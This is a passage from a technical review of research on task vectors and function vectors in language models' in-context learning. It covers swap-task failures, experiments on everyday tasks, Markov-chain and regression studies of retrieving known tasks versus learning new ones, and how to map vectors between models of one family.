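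Condensing the two demonstrations into one pair with equal weights makes both x̄ and ȳ equal to (1, 1). Both rows of Ŵ are then (1, 1), so it sends both e₁ and e₂ to (1, 1), an even mixture of the right answer and the wrong one. Other weights don't help, because both outputs are still multiples of ȳ. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

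### Swapping in real models

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in Llama-7B by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to change the case of whatever letter comes next. The table gives accuracy for six of their eight swap tasks.

| Swap | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | Demonstrations, both ways | Vector, both ways |
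|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The vectors did much worse on every swap than on either of its halves. In most cases demonstrations did too, which weakens the evidence from French and past tenses. Changing case gives the clearest result, because the model was perfect with demonstrations but right only about half the time with the vector. It could still produce the right letter, but did not reliably give it the right case.

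Vectors still worked for copying letters (0.98) and for antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations). Dong and colleagues match these two tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, y = x and y = −x. The match is doubtful for antonyms, because reversing the whole vector for "happy" would also reverse the properties it shares with "sad", such as being an adjective that describes a mood. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions, so the model never has to work out which side of the pair the query comes from.

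The extraction method may also contribute to the failures. A task vector comes from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, and in a swap task the dummy belongs to one side. If the dummy is a lowercase letter, the state at the arrow may encode "make this uppercase" rather than "change the case". Such a vector would work for about half of the test queries, so its expected score is half of its one-way accuracy. For the eight swap tasks, the expected scores are between 0.37 and 0.48, and the actual scores were between 0.33 and 0.55. Scoring the queries from the dummy's side separately would test this explanation.

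On either account, the extracted vector lacks one direction of the task or mixes the two. But the proof does not rule out a vector for swapping in a real language model, because the model's nonlinear layers could in principle make the effect of a "change the case" vector depend on the case of the query.

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should work better than one. Dong and colleagues took prompts with one to four ordinary demonstrations and replaced the state of every arrow with a separately extracted vector. On swap tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. The additional vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points on swap tasks in this model and less than one point in Pythia-12B. They attribute the small gain to the dominance of the last arrow, the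 only one that can attend to the whole prompt.

The comparison with one real demonstration also needs qualifying, because a task vector is evidently often better than a typical demonstration. In Llama-13B, a vector taken from ten demonstrations gave 85.2% on grammatical tasks, while a single ordinary demonstration gave 56.2%. On factual tasks the two were about equal, at 68.8% and 69.5%. It is therefore more accurate to describe the vector as a "representative" demonstration than as a "single" one.

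### Three thousand everyday tasks

Swap tasks are artificial, and a vector that fails on them might still work for most of the tasks people give a model. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested a much wider range. They started from Alpaca, a collection of written instructions with example inputs and outputs, and used a language model to select instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs. Language models then wrote 30 input-output pairs for each task. This produced 3,096 tasks, including classifying topics, rewriting sentences and finding errors. The 2025 version of the study covered only Llama-3-8B, and the later version added Qwen-3-8B.

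For each trial, they built a prompt from six demonstrations and a dummy query, extracted a task vector and tested it on a new input. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so another language model graded the outputs from 0 to 10, once for format and once for correctness. On a sample of 50 outputs, its grades closely matched a human annotator's.

The vectors worked best at an intermediate layer (layer 15 of 32 in Llama and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen), but Llama's average correctness stayed below 3 out of 10 at every layer. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. In a classification task, for example, the model might answer with one of the allowed labels, but not the correct one.

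Tikhonov and colleagues compared each vector with zero-shot prompting and with the full demonstrations to separate weak vectors from hard tasks. The vectors nearly matched demonstrations on tasks with a single step, such as translating a sentence into French, naming a topic or turning a statement into a command. They added little or nothing on tasks with several steps. For example, the model could label "Banana, Pen, Shark" as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal when given demonstrations, but with the vector it listed the three words in different orders. With the vector, it also failed to label the parts of speech in a sentence, and in Qwen the failures included sorting lists and matching items to their attributes.

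Length alone doesn't explain these failures, because the model could write a whole sentence in French with the vector. Once it has written the first few French words, it can infer from them that the rest should be in French, but it can't infer from the word "Banana" that a category should follow.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for where the missing information might be. The task was to turn a description of a car into a short record in JSON, a standard data format, with fields for colour, city and model. In one condition, they inserted the usual vector at the arrow. In the other, at each step, they patched in a state from the matching point of a demonstration's output. For example, they took the state at the punctuation just before "green" in the demonstration and inserted it just before the new car's colour. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token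 over 100 descriptions.

| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Matching state at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The field names are weak evidence, because they are identical in every demonstration and the patched state may already contain the next word. The values are stronger evidence. The demonstration's car was green and the new one was grey, so the patched state must have carried something like "give the colour here". The results are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that models form a new task representation before each part of a longer answer.

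The table is slightly biased against the single vector because it leaves out the opening bracket, the token that directly follows the arrow. The vector could therefore affect the listed tokens only through later attention to the arrow.

### Is the extraction method at fault?

A better way of building the vector might rescue some of these tasks. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, use every attention head and learn how much each one should count. For layer ℓ, their vector is

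v(ℓ) = Σ ω(ℓ, j) ā(ℓ, j), over the heads j in that layer,

where ā is the head's average output on the task and ω is its weight. They insert a separate vector at every layer and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the model gives correct answers on prompts with shuffled labels. The model's own parameters stay fixed. In GPT-J, this means learning 448 numbers for each task.

The learned vectors had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, across 15 tasks that were each tested with and without examples in the prompt. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on all queries, including those that GPT-J gets wrong when the prompt contains examples.

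| Task | No vector | Function vector | Task vector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| Person to occupation | 0.0% | 4.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |
| Synonym | 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| Person to sport | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.6% | 16.0% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

Todd and colleagues had found that inserting a vector had little effect in GPT-J on several tasks, including synonyms, sports and sentiment. Learned weights improved the results on all three but left them below 20%, so the choice of heads explains only some of the failure. Part of the improvement also comes from inserting a vector at every layer. An older method that does this without learned weights reached 46.4% on antonyms.

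Producing these vectors also takes about 120,000 training steps per task with correct answers, so their success doesn't show that the model forms the same combination when it reads demonstrations. The same limitation applies to *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, which trains the vector directly and reports higher accuracy than extraction.

Saglam and colleagues also conclude that earlier methods fail "beyond text", by which they mean on numerical functions rather than images or sound. They used small GPT-2 models trained to predict a function's value from example inputs and outputs. The functions included linear functions and small neural networks. These models become inaccurate on prompts longer than any in their training, so the researchers tested whether a vector could restore their accuracy. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions, and the older every-layer method made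 predictions worse. Learned weights brought the error on long prompts close to its normal level.

This is a questionable test of whether a vector encodes a function. The long prompts still contain all the examples, so a vector could help by correcting how the model handles unfamiliar positions, without specifying the function. Saglam and colleagues argue against this explanation because ordinary fine-tuning did not fix the problem, even though it had about 196,000 adjustable numbers and their method had 96. But the failure of fine-tuning doesn't show that the vector works by encoding the task. Inserting the vector for one function into a prompt that demonstrates another would be a more informative test.

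### Adding and mixing tasks

If complex tasks need several pieces of information, perhaps an experimenter can add the pieces together. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. To build a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they combined three simpler ones:

v(capital of last) = v(capital of first) + v(copy last) − v(copy first).

The subtraction removes "first" and "copy", which should leave "capital" and "last". The combined vector scored 60%, while ten demonstrations of the full task scored 32%. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and demonstrations scored 45%.

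The capitals result shows that a model can score low with demonstrations on a task it is able to do. The model may have had trouble inferring a two-part rule from the demonstrations, while the simpler prompts made each part clear. The French result shows that the sum can fail even when the model can do the task. The method assumes that moving from "first" to "last" changes the vector in the same way whatever else the task involves. The additive structure found by Wang and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because their sum combines demonstrations of one task rather than vectors for different tasks.

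Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) report that adding vectors can also approximate the vectors for complex tasks in vision-language models. As with the French example, a good approximation would still need to pass an accuracy test.

Mixing whole tasks works better than combining their parts. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that mixed several tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each in random order. One prompt contained sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave 52% probability to one form of the correct answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three. This fits a Bayesian account, in which the model averages over the tasks that the prompt might be demonstrating.

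To see whether vectors could reproduce this, Xiong and colleagues blended two task vectors in Llama-3 8B:

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂.

When the blend was patched in, the model gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers, and changing λ shifted the balance between them. But the model gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with mixed demonstrations, and the balance followed λ less closely. A blended vector can therefore produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it. The mixture also lasts for only one token, since the model generally continues with a single task once it has begun answering.

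A blend of tasks differs from a swap, though the two may look alike. In the mixed prompt, each form of the sum is a correct answer to the same query. In a swap, only one of two operations is right, and the query determines which. The output (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example would be a reasonable response to the mixed prompt but a failure on the swap.

### Negation and symbolic operations

Some tasks depend on the structure of a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two such tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. One was to find the negation word in a sentence, and the other was to find its *scope*, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope runs from "call" to "often". They scored vectors only on sentences the model had handled correctly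 with ten demonstrations.

Vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Vectors for finding the scope of the negation reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the form of the answer. They still did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope, so answer length can't fully explain the low accuracy.

The success is less impressive than it looks because all the sentences contained "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that only made "not" more likely would often be right. The failure on the last-word version is also hard to interpret. GPT-J scored 24.5% with demonstrations and Qwen 32.6%, while a simple baseline reached 56.9%. With so few correct answers, some of the sentences that passed the filter may have been lucky guesses, which no vector should be expected to reproduce.

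Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked whether an operation learned on one set of symbols carries over to another. The symbols were the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the sixteen four-digit binary strings. The operations were to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image. Shan first recorded how the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differed between two operations on the same input x:

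Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x).

Adding the difference for an integer to a prompt that asks for the next letter should make the model give the previous letter. For the letter "i", the answer should change from "j" to "h".

Only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations passed both rounds of testing, which were run separately. It was the example just described, changing "next" to "previous" between integers and letters. The vector moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer, measured by the relative probability of the two answers. A vector for the wrong operation moved it 29%, and random vectors had almost no effect, so roughly half of the shift was specific to the operation.

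The count of one in 36 mostly reflects how well the model could perform the operations. In the second round, 30 combinations never reached the causal test because the model was not accurate enough. The method is also an easier test than using a single task vector for all sixteen inputs, because it computes a new difference for each input.

### Predicting which tasks will fail

A single extracted vector is unlikely to work for a task in which the query determines which operation to perform. The swap experiments are good evidence for this because the same model could do each half of the task with a vector, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the failure. For a new task, it is useful to sort the queries by the operation they need, because an average accuracy of 50% could mean that the vector works half the time in each group, or that it always works in one group and never in the other.

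A single vector is also likely to fail on tasks whose answers need a different operation at each step. Answer length matters less than whether the beginning of the answer makes the rest predictable. Patching a state at a later step can show whether the missing information exists elsewhere in the model.

There is less evidence about tasks that depend on the structure of the input, such as finding the scope of a negation or counting the fruits in a list. A patch may fail on these tasks because it overwrites information about the input. Comparing patches that replace the activation with patches that add to it would help to check this.

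Models also tend to perform poorly on tasks with these properties. Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the quality of a model's internal task encoding predicts its accuracy with demonstrations, and Nadaf's vectors worked best on tasks that the models already did well zero-shot. A vector might therefore fail only because the task is hard for the model.

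Dividing the vector's accuracy by accuracy with demonstrations removes some of this confusion, and it can reverse a ranking. In Llama-7B, the vector scored lower on swapping present and past (0.33) than on swapping present and gerund (0.41). But accuracy with demonstrations was 0.52 on the first task and 0.80 on the second, so the vector recovered 63% of that accuracy on the first and 51% on the second. The ratio is unreliable when accuracy with demonstrations is close to chance.

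Before concluding that a task has no vector, an experimenter can try to train one. If the trained vector works on new queries from every part of the task, the problem was in the extraction. None of these studies trained a vector for the swap tasks, so it is still unknown whether one exists.

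## Telling retrieval of a known task from learning a new one

Extracted vectors work well for naming capitals, giving antonyms and translating words, tasks that a language model has probably met many times in training. This success has two possible explanations. On the *retrieval* reading, the vector selects a procedure that the model learned in training but contains nothing of the procedure itself, much as a catalogue number identifies a book. On the *description* reading, the vector specifies the rule that the demonstrations follow, and the later layers carry out whatever rule it specifies. Only a vector that describes its task would be general-purpose in the strong sense, because it could specify a rule the model has never met.

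Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference, which fits the idea that it retrieves a task the model already knows. Hendel and colleagues' view that the vector represents the rule fits the idea that it describes the task. Nadaf found that steering works best on tasks the models already do well zero-shot. This fits retrieval, but it could also fit description, since a description of a familiar rule might be easier for a model to carry out.

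### The Bayesian formula

Researchers often treat in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. In the notation of Kwon and colleagues,

P(y | x, Z) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | Z) dv.

Here x is the query, Z the demonstrations, y a possible answer and v the task, which the model has to infer. P(v | Z), the *posterior*, is the probability of task v given the demonstrations, and P(y | x, v) is the probability of the answer if the task is v. The formula averages the predictions for all possible tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability.

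Kwon and colleagues also use v for the extracted vector, but the two may differ. As long as the demonstrations still fit several tasks, a single extracted vector would have to encode the whole mixture of those tasks.

The two readings differ in which tasks v can range over, which the formula leaves open. Suppose a model has trained on rolls of three loaded dice and now sees rolls of a fourth. If v covers only the three known dice, the model can only mix their probabilities. As the rolls accumulate, the posterior settles on the known die that fits best, so the predictions never become correct. If v covers every possible die, the model can estimate the new die's probabilities from the rolls, and its predictions keep improving.

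Training on a finite set of tasks favours retrieving those tasks over learning new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest possible training error on such a set is the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains exactly the training tasks. A model that reached this optimum would only retrieve tasks it was trained on.

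### A vector that identifies a stored chain

Researchers can choose a small model's training tasks and then check what the vector contains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this with Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 transition probabilities describes it completely. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from K different chains, each of which counts as a task.

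Some models memorised the K chains. They identified which one had produced the sequence and used the transition table stored in their weights. Others counted what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence. Counting works for any chain, but it needs a longer sequence than memorising does to predict well.

The memorising models form a task vector φ. They encode each pair of neighbouring states, average the encodings over the sequence, and combine the average with the current state:

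φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s(i−1), s(i)), prediction = ψ(s(n), φ).

The researchers took φ from a sequence produced by chain A and patched it into a run on a sequence from chain B. The model then applied chain A's transition probabilities to the current state of the second sequence. This doesn't show whether φ contains the name of chain A or a description of its transitions, because either would have the same effect. A similar result in a large language model would look like strong evidence that the vector encodes the task, but it would leave the same question open.

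To find out which it was, Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders on φ. One had to name the chain, and the other had to recover how often each state had followed each other state. Neither decoder is informative alone, since knowing the chain reveals something about its transitions and vice versa. They therefore built comparison vectors, some optimised for naming the chain and others for recovering the transition frequencies, and rescaled each decoder's loss:

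score = (L(φ) − L(own)) / (L(other) − L(own)).

L(own) is the loss with vectors optimised for the decoder's purpose, and L(other) is the loss with vectors optimised for the other purpose. A score of 0 means that φ works as well as a vector optimised for the decoder's purpose. A score of 1 means that φ works no better than a vector optimised for the other purpose, which would contain useful information only incidentally.

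For transition frequencies, the score was above 1 at every vector size and number of chains tested. For the chain's identity, it was below 1 unless there were too many chains for the vector's size. The paper concludes that φ encodes the posterior over the stored chains and not the transition probabilities. This is purely retrieval of known tasks, and it passes the patching test.

The number of chains determined which solution a model learned. Below about 94 chains, the models memorised from the start. Above that number, they first learned to count, then switched to memorising with enough further training. The researchers estimate that this switch would not happen above roughly 7,000 chains. The lower threshold depends on which solution develops faster. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the development of counting, and rose about tenfold when they gave the model the identity of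 each chain.

The counting models can handle new chains without a task vector. Their second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and identifies what came next. A large model might likewise learn a new task from its demonstrations without condensing the task into one vector, in which case an extracted vector would contain little information about it.

A task vector can also support predictions on new chains. The researchers built a simplified network that had to pass all its information about the chain through the average φ. This network predicted new chains about as well as counting does if it was trained on many chains and φ had at least about 100 entries, enough for a full transition table. When trained on few chains, it memorised them, even if φ was large enough to hold the table. The same mechanism can therefore retrieve a known task or describe a new one, depending on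 the diversity of the training tasks and the size of the vector.

### Two modes in one model

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found retrieval and learning side by side in the same small models. They used loaded dice, Markov chains with six states, and linear regression with six weights. When a model had trained on three tasks, its hidden state in the middle layers was close to

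h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν.

In this equation μ is the average hidden state at that position, and ν depends only on the current token. Each task vector θ is the average state for one task after a long context, minus the overall average. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1.

The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. The hidden state starts near the centre and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates. Its position reflects the terms of the Bayesian formula, because the weights on the corners closely matched the true posterior. When the researchers moved the state to a random point in the triangle, the predictions shifted towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Xiong and colleagues' blended vectors had a similar but less exact effect in Llama-3 8B.

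Positions in the triangle cannot describe every six-sided die, because the triangle has two dimensions and a die has five free probabilities. Yan and colleagues prove a more general result. If tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, then under certain smoothness conditions a model that predicts new tasks accurately must use hidden states outside that span. This limits what known task vectors can express, whereas the rank limit Dong and colleagues derive concerns how a model applies an inserted vector.

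To see whether models do use other states, the researchers trained them on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, which supplied the rest. Models trained on few rare tasks treated new tasks as mixtures of known ones. Models trained on many rare tasks learned to make predictions on new tasks from the statistics of the context, and their hidden states on those tasks were nearly orthogonal to the common task vectors.

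The researchers then removed each set of directions from the hidden states. The table gives the resulting rise in loss as a percentage of the reduction in loss that the context normally provides. At 100% the context no longer helps, and above that the model does worse than it would without context.

| Setting | Common-task directions removed: common tasks | Common-task directions removed: new tasks | New-task directions removed: common tasks | New-task directions removed: new tasks |
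|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by 2 to 3%. This is good causal evidence that one model can retrieve familiar tasks and learn new ones using largely separate directions.

The shift towards learning depended on the amount of data per rare task. The rare tasks always shared 10% of the training data, so adding more tasks left less data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per task constant, the shift did not occur within the range they could test, and making the network wider only delayed it. This agrees with the lower threshold for Markov chains, where memorising also slows down as the number of chains grows.

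In all these settings, a compact summary of the context is enough for prediction, but Yan and colleagues also tested a case where no such summary exists. Each task was one of 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets (a *Dyck language*), and the brackets appeared in order among random digits. In the other settings, the task and the current token together determined nearly the whole hidden state after a long context. In the bracket setting, even the full string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state at positions where a bracket had to match one far back.

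A running count of unclosed brackets did little better, leaving 58 to 84% of the variation unexplained. The full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the model evidently kept the whole history. It predicted almost as well as possible, but its hidden states never settled around a fixed point for each task. An experimenter could still average those states, but the result would not be a task vector in Yan and colleagues' sense. Long memory alone doesn't prevent the states from settling, because Yan and colleagues' results held for chains in which the next state depends on the previous ten.

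### How task encodings form

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on linear regression, y = w·x, with new weights w for every prompt. The weights vary continuously, so the model cannot look them up in a finite list, and a working vector has to carry some information about their values. In a three-layer model, inserting the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Whether a model forms a usable vector also depends on details that have little to do with the task.

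Here the vector describes the task, but only within a family of tasks. It conveys the values of w, while the knowledge that the function is linear comes from the model's weights. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, reach a compatible result for simplified regression models. If the tasks in a family differ along only a few dimensions, the recoverable information about the task should lie in a small subspace that matches those dimensions.

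Yang and colleagues found task vectors only when nothing separated x from y in the prompt, whereas the prompts of Hendel and colleagues had a separator. The vectors were clearest in shallow models, and around the point where further examples stopped improving the predictions. In deeper models the information was spread over several layers. In an eight-layer model, predictions made from the vector were hardly better than guessing, although the model did the task well from examples.

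Adding a second term to the training loss, which measures the model's error when it has only the query and an inserted vector from a chosen layer, changed this. The vector then worked nearly as well as the examples if that layer was in the middle of the network or later. The models also performed as well as before, or better, on unfamiliar prompts, such as one that switched tasks partway through. A transformer can therefore learn to form a strong, portable vector, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

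Han and colleagues studied how well large models separate tasks internally. They used twelve tasks in two groups. In one group, the model had to find the first word of a given part of speech in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two binary numbers. The inputs look alike within each group, so a model cannot identify the task from them alone. For each prompt, they took the hidden state just before the answer and found the ten most similar states from other prompts. *Task decodability* is the share of prompts for which most of these neighbours come from the same task as the prompt.

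Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (three sizes) were generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Decodability and accuracy also rose together across OLMo-7B's public training checkpoints. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct clusters, while those for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with states from prompts with random answers. Patching in the average state for the right task improved accuracy by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks but only about 2% on overlapping ones.

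The researchers also fine-tuned either the first or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and separately tried a better prompt without any fine-tuning.

| Condition | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary numbers: decodability | Binary numbers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
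| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Better prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning the early layers helped most, which fits their view that early layers identify the task and later ones carry it out. The other rows show a weaker link between decodability and accuracy. Fine-tuning the last layers more than doubled accuracy on binary numbers without changing decodability, and the better prompt made the parts of speech almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy only slightly. A model can fail because it doesn't identify the task or because it can't carry it out.

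High decodability doesn't show whether a model is retrieving a known task or learning a new one, because task vectors could form separate clusters whether they identified stored tasks or described new rules. A model can also perform well without separate clusters. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on four kinds of regression. It failed at quadratic regression but did well on the other three, although its hidden states for those three overlapped. Removing attention heads one at a time suggested that the model used the same algorithm for all three.

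### Signs of both readings in large models

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke down task vectors from Gemma-1 2B with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Applying it directly returned many irrelevant features, so the researchers adjusted the weights to use as few features as possible while still making the model perform the task. This removed about 70% of the active features with little or no loss of effect.

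*Task-detection features* respond when the text has just completed an instance of a task, and 97% of their activation in the prompts fell on the demonstrated outputs. *Task-execution features* respond just before an answer, and 90% of their activation fell on the arrows. Removing the detection features made the matching execution features much weaker on most tasks, though the link was weak for naming a person's profession and forming gerunds. The model therefore seems to detect the task at the outputs and pass this information to the next arrow.

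The execution features also respond in ordinary text. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word appears. This supports retrieval, since the model apparently reuses something it learned from normal writing. Translation tasks, however, share a general feature and need a second one for the language. If features combine like this, a new combination could specify a task that the model has never practised. The method is also somewhat biased towards finding retrieval, because the autoencoder learns its dictionary from features that recur in text, so a truly new rule would have no entry of its own.

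*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of large models, uses similar terms for a different distinction. It identifies "task recognition" heads, which attend more to the demonstrated labels, and "task learning" heads, which attend more to the query. Recognition here means working out which labels are possible, so finding both kinds of heads doesn't show that a model can learn new rules.

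Yan and colleagues looked for their two modes in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks came from Todd and colleagues, and the unfamiliar ones applied an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, as the number of demonstrations grew, hidden states for familiar tasks approached the matching task vectors, while those for unfamiliar tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to them.

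This is weaker evidence than the experiments on small models, because the researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models. Most directions in a large hidden state are nearly orthogonal to any three vectors. Changing the answer may also change its format, and Opiełka and colleagues found that a difference in format alone can make two vectors for the same concept nearly orthogonal.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) gives the best example of a large model following an unlikely rule. The prompts contain sums that are off by one, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". All six models tested learned to add the extra one at least some of the time, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with their outputs on prompts that showed correct sums. Accuracy on the off-by-one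 task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the correct sum every time.

Adding the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to other prompts, such as "2=2, 3=?", also shifted the model towards answering 4. Each head supplied part of the effect. For example, one promoted the next number and another suppressed the previous one. The rule as a whole is unlikely to occur in training data, but adding one is very familiar, so the model may have combined two procedures it had already learned.

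### An experiment on a large model

The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains won't carry over to large language models, because they depend on the size of the network and of the chains, and nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training data. Other details may not carry over either. In Yang and colleagues' small models, using an arrow as the separator prevented a task vector from forming, but in large models researchers find the vector at the arrow. The logic of the patching result for Markov chains does carry over. It shows that a vector can switch tasks and work on new queries while containing only the identity of a stored task, so similar results in a large model cannot rule out retrieval.

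The main obstacle to a test on a large model is that experimenters can't tell which tasks are new to it. They could get around this by controlling what the model has practised:

1. Combine 12 operations on words with 12 operations on the result, giving 144 rules. One rule might be to take the antonym and give its last letter, so that "hot" becomes "d".
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on prompts that demonstrate a random half of the rules, and another copy on the other half. Each rule is then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out.
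3. Keep only the rules that both copies perform well from demonstrations.
4. Extract a vector for each rule from each copy, insert it into zero-shot runs of the same copy, and divide its accuracy by the accuracy with demonstrations.

If task vectors retrieve rules the model has already learned, a rule's vector should work well only in the copy that practised that rule. The other copy's errors should often match a rule it did practise, such as giving the first letter of the antonym. If the vectors describe the rules instead, they should work about equally well in both copies.

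Even with equal success, the vector might only combine references to two operations the model already knows. A harder set of rules could assign random letters to categories, such as "k" for animals and "b" for tools, with different assignments for each rule. The remapped-label test by Shih and colleagues gives some reason to expect failure, since their vectors did not follow arbitrary label assignments. Success on words that were not in the demonstrations would be the strongest evidence that the vector encodes the rule itself.

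If the vectors fail on new rules, the experimenter has to check whether the model bypasses the vector, as the counting models do. One way is to run the prompt with demonstrations but block attention from the query and the final token to the demonstrations after the layer the vector came from. If accuracy drops sharply, the later layers were getting the rule directly from the demonstrations. If accuracy stays high, the rule had already reached the query or the final token, and the extraction method failed to capture it.

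## Moving a vector between models of one family

A vector from one model usually can't be added to another model of the same family, because the models represent each token with a different number of values. Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B uses 3,584. Copying also fails between models of equal width, because an axis in one model's residual stream need not correspond to the same axis in another's. For example, if one model marks antonym tasks with (1, 0) and plural tasks with (0, 1), and a second model does the reverse, a copied antonym vector would make the second model form plurals.

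### Fitting a map between two models

An experimenter can learn to translate between the two spaces by giving both models the same text:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run both models on ordinary text and save their hidden states at every token. Models of one family usually share a tokenizer, so each state in the source model has an exact counterpart in the target model.
3. Find the matrix A and the constant vector b that make h_target ≈ A h_source + b as accurate as possible on average. *Ridge regression* does this with a penalty on large entries in A, which keeps the fit stable when there are few states to learn from.
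4. Multiply the source vector by A, add the result to the target model's residual stream, and choose its strength afresh.

Adding v to a source state h changes its translation from Ah + b to A(h + v) + b. The difference is Av, because the constant b cancels. A function vector is added to an existing state, so translating it requires only A. A task vector, as Hendel and colleagues define it, replaces the whole state, so translating it requires the full map Ah + b, which must be accurate for everything in the state, not just for one direction.

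In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give this rule for steering vectors and explain why probes need a different one. A probe w scores a state h by the product w·h. To use the probe in the target model, we convert the target's state into the source's space with a reverse map M and score it there, which is the same as applying the probe Mᵀw to the original target state. Successfully transferring a probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a steering vector will also transfer.

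Sadeghi and Becker also fit their maps on neutral text without concept labels. This is a useful precaution because a map fitted on examples of a concept could learn to link the two models' representations of it. A map fitted only on neutral text can transfer the concept only if the models already encode it along corresponding directions.

Some loss is unavoidable when the models' widths differ. A linear map from Gemma-2-2B can reach at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B, and a map in the other direction must discard at least 1,280. Only a test of its effect can show whether a task vector depends on the missing dimensions.

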